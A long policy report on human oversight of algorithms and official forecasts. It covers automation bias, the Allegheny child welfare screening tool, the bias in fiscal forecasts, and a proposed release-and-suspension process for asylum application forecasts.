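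Green is also concerned about who gets blamed when an algorithm is wrong. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective was the human in the loop, but the people who chose to use the system had more power over the outcome. Green would make institutions mainly responsible and require them to justify an algorithm publicly before using it.

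In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) repeat this criticism for current AI systems and cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creative ones. Adding people made the results worse where the AI was better than people, but the combination outperformed people alone where people were better than the AI.

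This is a demanding standard, since officials working with the AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than officials working without it. The review also shows that the value of a reviewer depends on the task, so oversight can still work in some cases. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, but says that how much is an open empirical question.

### The Allegheny hotline

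The best-known case of staff correcting a government algorithm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers at its child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to "screen in" for investigation. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child will be taken into care or reported again and scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

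After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had sometimes shown workers a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because workers had no choice about those.

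Workers did use the tool. They screened in about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it can afford. But the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent among reports that the correct score would have marked as mandatory. They did not follow the tool blindly, though, as their decisions after the launch show:

| Score on the worker's screen | Share screened in |
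|---|---|
| Mandatory, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory only because of the fault | 57% |
| 11 to 15, but too low | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, other cases | around 30% |

Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports that should have been marked for mandatory investigation, they sent about the same share for investigation whatever score the screen showed, even when the displayed risk of a child entering care was more than 12 points too low. But they also investigated 57 per cent of the cases wrongly marked as mandatory. The rules may explain part of the difference, since workers could freely investigate a low-scoring family but needed approval not to investigate a high-scoring one. Workers may also have considered a missed case of abuse worse than an unnecessary visit.

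The comparison treats the recalculated score as correct, although that score is only a prediction. Later events give the comparison some independent support. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, and to 15 per cent of the rest. The people who visited these families reached the same view as the call workers, though nobody can know what visits to the families who were not investigated would have found.

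Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions by the same hotline and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the tool alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. A summary of the study by the research group GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant to the child's current situation.

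A smaller gap does not prove that decisions improved, because the two groups of children may have different needs. The size of the reduction also depends on the comparison. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch and found that the gap between Black and white children narrowed only slightly. The two results are compatible, because the workers greatly reduced the disparity that the tool would have produced alone, but the disparity that remained was close to what it had been before they had the tool.

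### Why the results differ

Allegheny's workers had information that the tool lacked. They heard the call, and they could look up a family's correct history in the county's records when the tool had received a zero. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the AI and the professionals the same six facts about each applicant. A reviewer with the same facts as a model can add little except a different weighting of them, which may well be worse. The experiment is therefore a fair test of reviewers who see only the model's inputs, but a harsh test of oversight in general.

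Whether officials catch an error also depends on what kind it is. A worker who checks can find a false zero in a family's record because it contradicts other records. But nothing on the screen shows the worker that a model favours men because men did better in its training data.

The call workers also had the advantage of time to inspect the underlying data, as De-Arteaga and colleagues mention. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Border work may be more like this marking task than like the hotline. Police already review AI analyses of air passenger records to decide which travellers to investigate, and Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in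 *Better together?*, list over-reliance, lack of time and lack of knowledge as reasons why such reviewers may fail to correct the AI.

Allegheny's workers were also free to disagree, within limits. They and their supervisors screened out about a third of even the cases marked as mandatory. But the judges in Green's review had more freedom and often used it badly, so freedom helps only people who have good grounds to disagree. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed felt bound by their employer's interests, although nothing in the experiment stopped them from rejecting the AI's advice.

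The case for feedback is weaker. Gaudeul's participants asked for it, but De-Arteaga and colleagues do not list it among the reasons for the workers' success. Hotline workers get only partial feedback, because an investigation shows whether a family needed help, but they may never find out about a family whose call they screened out.

Experience may be the hardest advantage to keep. The workers De-Arteaga and colleagues studied had learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether new recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, which also examines decisions at a child abuse hotline, gives some reason for concern, because less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions without them. Following a good score closely can be sensible, and senior workers' decisions may partly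 reflect habit, since they were far more likely to screen cases in. But if new staff never learn to judge a case without the score, the county could lose its ability to notice a fault like the one in 2016.

### Explanations, training and the screen

Green's review of the evidence suggests that understanding an algorithm does not help reviewers oversee it, although many policies assume it does. Explanations have made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones, and in one experiment, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how many points the AI had given each applicant for gender and nationality, and followed the generic AI just as often as the fair one.

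The Allegheny tool gave workers only a score, with no reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether this helped. If the tool had shown its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the original records.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. They copied each criminal history across Black and white, male and female candidates, so differences in the parole rate between these groups could not come from differences in past crimes.

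With the chart, participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. The improvement over the AI's recommendations without the chart was only marginal. These recommendations were balanced, so they probably account for much of the effect. The sample was also small, and a random number generator supplied the amount of bias shown in the simulated charts. Still, the contrast with the Joint Research Centre's result suggests that a warning may work better beside each decision than in the instructions at the start, a hypothesis worth testing on officials.

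Training has a poor record when it only tells people about bias. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a large experiment at a company where employees attended lectures and took a test of unconscious associations. They became more aware of their biases and more motivated to correct them, but their decisions did not improve, perhaps because nobody had shown them how to change their answers. Green reports that automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Accountability looks more promising. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

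Faas and colleagues asked their participants to design a better screen for checking exam marks. The participants wanted a clear description of their role, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline answers rather than recheck everything. The workshops recorded what people wanted and how they felt, but did not test whether such a screen would help them find more errors.

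### From individual scores to totals

Like the Allegheny tool, forecasts of totals depend on inputs that someone can check today. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the answer, such as whether an engine is on fire, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions of future behaviour. Approving a forecast involves both diagnosis and prediction. Nobody knows how many people will apply for asylum next year, but an official can find out whether last month's count of zero border crossings is real or the result of a failed data feed. The Allegheny result supports giving reviewers access to the original data and time to look at it, but gives much less support to letting them replace the forecast with their own expectation.

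Reviewers have less outside information about a national total than about an individual case. A call worker hears new details with every report, while an official reviewing next year's asylum forecast may know little that the analysts do not. Regional staff are in a better position if they know, for example, that a reception office will close for a month.

Selective adherence could also affect how officials review forecasts, although these experiments did not test this. A forecast total does not describe a person of a particular ethnic background, but officials have beliefs about which nationalities will come and whether a new law will deter them. An official who expects the law to work may check only the high forecasts, much as analysts may recheck only an unwelcome revenue figure. An agency could test for this by asking reviewers to write down their own estimates before they see the model's,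 then comparing how closely they questioned forecasts above and below their own.

If a risk score makes people give more weight to risk, as in Green and Chen's loan experiment, a prominent forecast of arrivals may also make ministers give more weight to numbers than to the needs of those who arrive. This too is only an inference from individual decisions.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one must know the true outcome to tell whether a reviewer was biased. In hiring, the answer may depend on a court's view of what counts as discrimination. Reviewers are easier to judge on most forecasts of totals, because the actual figure eventually becomes known.

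Collecting enough cases is difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 66 versus 57 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an agency would need about 450 decisions in each group. A hospital with daily forecasts could collect 900 decisions in two and a half years, but a ministry with annual forecasts cannot learn from its own record whether its reviewers catch errors. The ministry could instead give reviewers old forecasts, some with deliberate faults such as a missing month or a false zero, and count how many of the faults they find.

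## Who should oversee a forecast and with what powers

The Allegheny call workers caught many faulty scores because they had information that the tool lacked, time to look at it and some freedom to disagree. Few people who handle a forecast of a total have all three. An analyst who notices a broken data feed usually cannot stop publication, and the official who can may see only a one-page summary.

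### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out in full the four conditions that the EDPS adopted. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option", and so would a comments box that nobody reads. An unattractive option still counts, so an official who could delay a forecast has causal power even if the delay would be embarrassing. The second condition is epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. The third is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a very dull task can prevent. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving due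 weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation therefore cannot fairly blame an overseer for a mistake if it gave them neither the power nor the knowledge to prevent it. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who did, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern feelings rather than performance, but an official whose only real option is to approve a forecast may well stop treating it as their concern.

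Suppose the forecast for Region B is again 400 applications a month, although about 500 people have applied each month for a year. A junior analyst has calculated the mean error and knows that the forecast is too low. The analyst has excellent epistemic access but little causal power, because they can only email the manager. Their self-control is doubtful if 20 regional forecasts are due by Friday. They probably want an accurate figure, but someone on a temporary contract may not want to be responsible for delaying the ministry.

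The senior official who approves the forecast can hold it or change it, but has seen only the national total, which looks normal, and has ten minutes to decide. The official also answers for a budget that assumes 400, so their intentions may conflict. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of a recruitment manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates.

Neither the analyst nor the official is an effective overseer alone, and together they are no better unless the official learns in time what the analyst knows. The agency could let the analyst force a decision by holding a forecast for two working days when it fails a test chosen in advance, and require the official to lift the hold in writing. It could also print each region's mean error beside its forecast so that the official knows enough to decide.

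Requiring officials to give reasons can make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it may backfire if only overrides require a report. An official who suspects an error but cannot fully explain it may approve the forecast to avoid the paperwork. Asking for a short reason for approvals too would reduce that temptation. Faas and colleagues suggest that a motivating job makes overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, but they accept that design may not stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

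### Matching powers to people

An overseer can have several powers over a forecast. One is to question it, which the analysts must answer, and another is to return it to them for more work. The overseer can also hold its release until someone has settled a problem, or annotate the figure with a warning that stays attached to it. An override replaces the figure or sets it aside, and a suspension stops the use of the model. The overseer can also publish a dissent, which tells the public what is wrong with the figure without changing it.

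The table suggests how an agency that forecasts asylum applications might share these powers out.

| Who | What they know best | What they may gain from a wrong forecast | Suitable powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling team | Data, code and assumptions | A figure close to the last one protects their reputation | Annotate; hold briefly |
| Independent validator | Tests and past errors | Little either way, unless the modellers choose who gets the next contract | Question, return, hold |
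| Subject experts | Recent events missing from the data | A high figure draws attention and money to their field | Question, annotate |
| Department using the forecast | Capacity and the cost of errors | A high figure supports a larger budget; a low one reduces its obligations | Question, annotate |
| Minister | Policies not yet announced | A figure that fits a promise | Question; override openly; suspend |
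| Outside body | Methods and the long-run record | Little, if its funding is secure | Question, return, publish dissent |
| Parliament | What voters will pay for and accept | The majority may want the minister to look good, and the opposition the reverse | Question; suspend by law or through funding |
| People affected | Conditions on the ground | A high figure may bring services; a low one may spare a town new duties | Question, publish dissent |

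The modelling team knows the most about the model, but it should not approve its own work. If the team belongs to a private company, the public body may not be able to get a fault corrected. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in UK public services. One said that councils were to some extent at the mercy of suppliers, who did not always act on feedback in good time. A council that buys a forecast therefore needs a contract that lets it inspect the model, demand corrections and stop using it.

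Validators and subject experts need different powers because they find different faults. A validator can show that one region's forecasts have been too low for a year and send them back to the analysts. An expert may know that a neighbouring country is about to close its border, but past judgemental adjustments suggest that experts often misjudge how large an effect such events will have. It is safer for experts to give the analysts their information, with an estimate of the effect, than to change the forecast themselves.

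The minister has a legitimate reason to intervene, since the government may be the only one that knows, for example, that a new residence scheme will start in March. But a minister who wants 600 places when the forecast is 500 applicants can fund 600 places without changing the forecast. If the minister does replace the figure, both numbers should be published and the new one attributed to the minister, so that Parliament and the public can judge the model and the minister separately.

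The people affected are the hardest to include in oversight. With asylum forecasts, municipalities can object that their hostels are full, but most of next year's asylum seekers are still abroad, so refugee organisations have to speak for them. These groups can seldom check the model, so the power to correct individual figures would help them little. They can contribute more to decisions about what the forecast should cover and how officials may use it.

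Gaube and colleagues also recommend sharing oversight among several people, as long as each has explicitly assigned tasks. Without assigned tasks, everyone in a table like the one above could have noticed the error, but nobody was responsible for checking for it.

### Evidence from budget forecasts

The best evidence on independence comes from governments' forecasts of their own finances. Ministers have an obvious interest in optimism, because a forecast surplus lets them put off tax rises and spending cuts. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. The average forecast was too optimistic by these amounts:

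| Horizon | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Growth rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Errors grow with the horizon, but honest forecasts should err towards pessimism as well as optimism. Frankel's explanation is that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Three years ahead, the US and UK forecasts were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP, about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so their governments had in effect kept forecasting that the deficit would disappear.

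The optimism was greater in booms. For every 1 per cent that output was above its trend, the three-year budget forecast was too high by a further 0.3 per cent of GDP. For countries subject to the euro area's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP, the figure was about 0.5. Most euro countries whose deficits exceeded the limit kept forecasting every year that they would return below it, until the crisis of 2010, according to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*. Euro members differ from other countries in many ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. But a forecast is easier to change than a budget, and a rule that judges governments partly on their forecasts rewards them for changing the forecast. A government would create the same temptation if it set a target for asylum applications and let the ministry responsible for meeting it produce the forecast.

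A target can also encourage pessimism. Frankel cites research showing that Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. An overseer therefore has to ask what a particular department gains from an error, instead of assuming that officials always prefer optimistic forecasts.

Frankel recommends Chile's solution. Since 2000, Chile's government has had to meet a budget target that adjusts for the state of the economy and the price of copper, its main export. Two panels of experts estimate how far output is from its trend and what the medium-term price of copper will be. Politicians still decide on taxes and spending, but they no longer control the two assumptions most open to wishful thinking.

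Chile's one-year budget forecasts were too pessimistic by an average of 1.4 per cent of GDP, but that average covers 1977 to 2009, and the panels existed for only the last third of that time. Copper prices also rose strongly from 2003 to 2008, which would have made many forecasts look cautious. The panels are a good example of how to separate a forecast from the people it might embarrass, but Chile's record is weak evidence of how much bias this removes.

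Studies of fiscal councils, independent bodies that scrutinise government budgets, cover many more countries. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) found tentative evidence that countries with a council had more accurate and possibly less optimistic budget forecasts. But governments that already care about sound forecasts may be more likely to create a council, so it is hard to tell whether councils improve forecasts.

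*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) addressed this problem by using the different dates at which countries introduced councils. It covered 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019 and found that councils reduced errors in forecasts of growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but revenue and spending forecasts took four to five. Metz and colleagues suggest that sustained scrutiny gradually changes governments' incentives. Their result concerns the size of errors, which can shrink while the bias stays in the same direction. It is still the clearest sign that outside oversight can improve an official forecast, and the delays suggest that one year is too soon to judge a new oversight body.

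An independent overseer can do little good without access to the information behind a forecast. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, examined deficit forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 and found that those of the European Commission and the OECD had some of the same faults as governments' own. Outside forecasters know that a government has private information, so they may use its figures as a guide to that information and reproduce the political bias in them. An outside body overseeing asylum forecasts would need the agency's case data and past forecasts, as well as the published total.

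Governments can also manipulate the assumptions an independent body must use. Frankel describes how US politicians gave tax cuts expiry dates that they did not intend to keep. The Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts for Congress, then had to issue a baseline forecast in which revenue recovered after the cuts expired. An independent body should be free to publish a second forecast based on the policy it thinks likely.

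Fiscal councils have very different powers. In the EU, five councils produce the economic forecast used for the budget and 14 endorse the government's forecast, according to the European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025). Councils in Finland and France only assess the government's forecast. Beetsma and colleagues note that the forecasts of a few older councils, in Belgium and the Netherlands, are binding. Many newer councils rely on a "comply or explain" duty, under which a government that rejects the council's view must explain why. This approach has had mixed results.

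For an asylum forecast, letting the overseer endorse or refuse to endorse the figures seems a sensible compromise. The agency would keep the forecasting close to its operational data, but it could not present a disputed figure as agreed.

### Approval before use

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages to address the weakness of individual reviewers. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions has to justify it in writing. Green would rule out some uses from the start, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

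If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should have a role only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

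Deciding how many places to fund needs much more discretion than forecasting next year's applications, because the forecast will turn out to be right or wrong. Green's scheme would therefore let a well-tested model set most forecasts while leaving the budget to people. This fits the evidence that small adjustments to forecasts seldom help, though people would still need to use judgement when the model does not account for a new law.

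An agency that proposes human oversight must show that the oversight works. Green suggests testing it first with lay people in a laboratory, then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. The agency could test reviewers before they start the job by giving them forecasts with planted faults.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and needs approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to report on a technology's proposed uses and effects. The city council discusses the report in public before accepting or rejecting it. A national agency could instead publish its plan, invite comments and explain how it responded to them, as US agencies do for new regulations.

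A published justification makes it harder for leaders to take credit for an algorithm and leave the blame to staff, because it commits the agency to one description of the algorithm. Green cites the Austrian employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but called it a mere "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Without a published justification, a migration agency could do the same by presenting a forecast as scientific when it asks for money and as "only one input" when the forecast fails.

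### Designing for distrust

Green's first stage still depends on someone judging the evidence competently and honestly. Another approach assumes that some overseers will lack the skill or the motive to do so. Democracies have long designed institutions on this assumption, for example by limiting terms of office, letting courts review governments, and putting twelve people on a jury partly in case one is corrupt. On this view, people have better reason to trust an institution that does not depend on its members' virtue.

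Applying institutional distrust to forecasts would require overseers to demonstrate their competence and publish their results. Validators would serve fixed terms to keep them from growing too close to the modellers. A panel would take the most important decisions, and no single body would hold every power. A municipality could appeal against an obligation based on a faulty forecast. These rules would apply to the official who approves a figure and to the auditor who examines it a year later.

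Some safeguards work against each other. A validator who leaves after three years takes away knowledge of how the model behaved in the last crisis and, if forecasts are annual, will have seen only three forecasts. Panels can cancel out individual errors, but members who talk before they vote may reinforce a shared mistake. An agency could replace one member of a three-person panel each year and collect each member's written opinion before the panel meets.

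### Cost, delay and diluted responsibility

The median EU fiscal council has 6.5 staff and a budget of about €900,000, according to the European Commission. That is a modest amount for checking a national budget, but far too much to spend on checking each hospital rota. Many councils also struggle to recruit because they have to follow civil service pay scales. About half are legally forbidden to take instructions, and finance ministries often strongly influence who leads them. An underfunded body whose members the ministry picks may make a forecast seem credible without examining it properly. It would be better for one outside body to check a country's most consequential forecasts and for validators inside each agency to check routine ones.

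Delaying a correction can also harm people. If an increase in Region B's forecast from 400 to 500 applications a month takes two months to approve, about 200 people will arrive without places prepared for them. Public approval is therefore better suited to the model and its permitted uses, which rarely change, than to each new figure. In an emergency, an agency could release the corrected forecast with a warning and have the outside body review it afterwards.

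Adding reviewers can also make each of them less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone has a 50 per cent chance of catching a fault. Three such reviewers working independently would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). But if each relies on the other two and so has only a 20 per cent chance of catching it, the three together would catch it 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³), slightly less often than one reviewer working alone.

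Unclear responsibility contributed to the failure of a UK government competition in 2012 to run trains on the West Coast main line. The Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin Trains. Revenue over the life of the contract depended on economic growth, so the department asked bidders for a loan that would cover a shortfall. Its tool for calculating the size of the loan mixed up figures that allowed for inflation with figures that did not. Virgin challenged the award in court, and in October the government cancelled the competition, expecting to repay bidders about £40 million. Ministers had approved the award without knowing of the faults, and no single senior official had been responsible for the project throughout.

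The tool was an ordinary financial model, and many people had handled it or its results. Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, then led the department's 2013 review of government models. The review recommended that each business-critical model have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. The owner would confirm that the checks were adequate and that users understood the model's limits and used its results appropriately. *The AQuA Book* first came out in 2015 to put the review's lessons into practice. Its 2025 edition divides the work between the commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver.

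These roles reduce the risk that people check their own work, and a named owner makes it less likely that everyone leaves the checking to someone else. The owner must know who is looking for faults and be able to stop the forecast, but need not find every fault personally. An owner who could not stop the forecast would be in much the same position as the Detroit detective, whom the police department disciplined over a system others had chosen.

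## Approving, recording and withdrawing a forecast

An owner with the power to stop a forecast can use that power only if they see the forecast before anyone acts on it. A release check gives them that chance, because the forecast must pass set tests and get a named person's approval before decision-makers may use it. Suppose the agency that covers Regions A and B has just run its model for next month. The model again forecasts 400 asylum applications for Region B, with an 80 per cent range of 300 to 500, although about 500 people have applied there each month for a year.

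### Freezing the model's output

Before anyone reviews a forecast, analysts save it with its input data, code and settings in a form that nobody can edit. They save any later change as a new version and keep the original, which the agency needs to work out whether an adjustment helped. Analysts should also log every run of the model, including those they discard.

Analysts who use a language model have to save its answers, since the same request may not produce the same answer again. Yorke ran the same GPT-4o set-up five times, and 5.4 per cent of the questions got a different label at least once. The provider may also update the model behind a product name, so the log needs to include the dated version where there is one. Analysts also need to back up the saved answers. Yorke tried 17 set-ups but lost the raw outputs along with the cloud environment that held them, and could analyse only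 the eight whose labels and scores survived.

### Estimates before seeing the model's

Each reviewer then writes down an estimate and a range before seeing the model's, because a machine's answer influences even experts. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

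That study shows the problem but did not test this remedy. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested something closer to it. In the experiment, 199 members of the public chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some used screens that made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's answer with an explanation. They also liked these screens least, so an agency should expect some complaints. The effect may not be as large for officials reviewing a forecast.

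Suppose three reviewers write 470, 500 and 540 for Region B. All three are well above the model's 400, which is a good reason to question the analysts, but not to replace 400 with the reviewers' average, because people's adjustments often make forecasts worse. If the reviewers had seen the 400 first, they might have written 420 or 430, and nobody would have noticed a disagreement.

Experts sometimes have to estimate a number that no data contain, such as the effect of a new law. In structured expert elicitation, they estimate alone, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates in private, and then a facilitator combines them. The facilitator can weight everyone equally or give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke compared the two methods in 2017 using 33 expert panels, and weighting by performance did better in 26. The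 result is encouraging but not conclusive, because Cooke invented the performance weighting method and the comparison used test questions rather than the quantities the panels had met to estimate. A migration agency could write test questions from its own records, such as how much applications rose after an earlier border closure.

First estimates take time. If three reviewers each estimate all 20 regions, the agency would need 60 a month. It could limit them to the national total and a few regions, but it should not choose only regions that have failed a test, because reviewers would soon learn that a request means something is wrong.

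### The adjustment log and the approval

The reviewers now see the model's forecast with its test results attached. If they or the analysts change it, they log the size of the change, the reason, the evidence, who made it and when it lapses. The lapse date prevents a correction for a temporary problem from staying in the forecast for years. A completed record for Region B might look like this:

| Entry | Region B |
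|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 400 (range 300 to 500) |
| Reviewers' first estimates | 470, 500, 540 |
| Test results | 100 too low on average over 12 months; six outcomes above the range |
| Adjustment | +80 for past error; lapses when analysts retrain the model |
| Released forecast | 480 (range 380 to 580) |
| Known weakness | Model responds too little to border crossings |
| Permitted uses | Reception places and staffing, but not the annual budget |
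| Approval | Head of planning, valid for one month |
| Use | Region prepared 533 places, the 75th percentile |
| Outcome | 510 applications; model's error 110, released forecast's error 30 |

The analysts added 80 instead of the full 100 because part of the past error may be due to chance. The last row shows separate scores for the model's forecast and the adjusted forecast, which give a forecast value added of 80 for this month.

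Yorke proposes a similar short record for AI outputs in general, covering the intended use, the version tested, any cases left out of the test and the rule for sending outputs to a reviewer. It would also list the properties that nobody has tested, which is useful because readers may otherwise assume that a property the record doesn't mention passed. Yorke has not tested whether such a record improves decisions. Most of the release check is likewise good practice supported by reasoning and past failures rather than by trials.

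The approver can approve the forecast, return it to the analysts or hold it, ideally for each region separately. An approver who holds only Region B's forecast can release Region A's on time, with a substitute figure for B. If the substitute is 500, the national total has to change from 1,400 to 1,500, and someone must be responsible for changing it. A hold also needs a deadline, or it can be used to suppress an unwelcome figure.

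### What decision-makers receive

The forecast goes to decision-makers with its range, its known weaknesses and its permitted uses. Officials sometimes leave out the range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. A numerical range beside a figure reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced it more. The participants were members of the public reading statistics about the present, so the evidence is indirect for officials reading forecasts. It still supports giving a range such as "380 to 580" rather than writing "subject to uncertainty".

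Even if an agency lists the permitted uses of its forecasts, it has to check some actual decisions to find out how people use them. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), found evidence that asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Copilot was not permitted for either purpose.

Officials note in the decision record which figure they used, what they used it for, and what else they considered. If Region B runs out of beds, the record shows whether the forecast was too low or the manager chose to prepare fewer beds than it implied. Analysts also need the record so that they can allow for feedback effects.

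### Limits that trigger suspension

Before an agency sees a model's errors, it should decide what would make it suspend the model. Otherwise it can tolerate errors that suit its budget, or abandon a sound model after one bad month.

A simple rule is to act when several outcomes in a row are above the forecast range. For a sound 80 per cent range, the chance of this is one in ten each month. In Region B, where the forecast is 100 too low, it is about one in two. If the months are independent, the average waiting times are as follows:

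| Outcomes above the range in a row | Wait for a false alarm | Wait for an alarm in Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 9 years | 6 months |
| Three | More than 90 years | 14 months |

With 20 regions, the rule of two would produce a false alarm about every five or six months. That is tolerable if an alarm only leads an analyst to investigate, but too frequent if it suspends the model. The cumulative-sum check does better than either version, because it detects Region B's error about as quickly as the rule of two and gives a false alarm only about once in 28 years. The agency could use the rule of two to hold a forecast and the cumulative sum to suspend the model.

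Some triggers do not depend on observed outcomes. The EDPS recommends that automated systems have guardrails that halt or modify their actions in conditions they are not equipped for, and that the systems alert the people using them. Forecasting software could, for example, stop without producing a figure when last month's border data are missing. A trigger can also be tied to an assumption. Migrationsverket assumed that a return programme would be in place by March 2027, and could have set a date on which the forecast would lapse if the programme was not yet law.

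### The fallback forecast

People still have to plan when a model is suspended. In 2020, after the pandemic had stopped school exams, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, set grades with an algorithm based partly on schools' past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, the EDPS reports, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how it applied the algorithm. Four days after the A-level results, the government replaced the algorithm's grades with the teachers'. By then universities had begun filling their courses using the algorithm's grades. Although the algorithm did not forecast a total, the episode shows the problem with choosing a fallback only after a model has failed.

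For Region B, the agency could fall back on last month's figure, which has had a smaller average error than the model. This would be a poor choice if the agency had suspended the model because of a broken data feed, since last month's figure might come from the same feed. The agency therefore needs a fallback for each kind of failure, and should test each fallback in the same hindcasts as the model.

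To withdraw a forecast, the agency has to reach everyone who used it. That requires a list of recipients, including those who only put the number into a formula, as Sweden does when it divides people who need housing among its counties. The agency should keep the withdrawn version in its archive, clearly marked, because people will need it to understand the decisions based on it. Before the model is used again, it should pass its tests on data that include the months in which it failed, and then someone outside the modelling team should approve its return.

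### Speed and scrutiny

Suppose a new forecast for Region B would lead officials to prepare 100 more places a month, and 10 per cent of unchecked forecasts contain a fault that would leave 300 people without a place. A review that catches half of these faults keeps an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 300 = 15 people from going without a place. Each day of delay leaves about three people without one, so a review that takes more than four or five days does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but an agency could estimate its own from past faults and delays.

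In an emergency, such as a sudden border closure, the agency can shorten the check without dropping it. Freezing the output and running the automatic tests takes minutes. One reviewer can write a first estimate, and one named person can approve the forecast as provisional, with a wider range and an expiry date a week away, and the full review follows during that week. The expiry date is essential because nobody has much reason to reopen a provisional figure once officials have planned around it.

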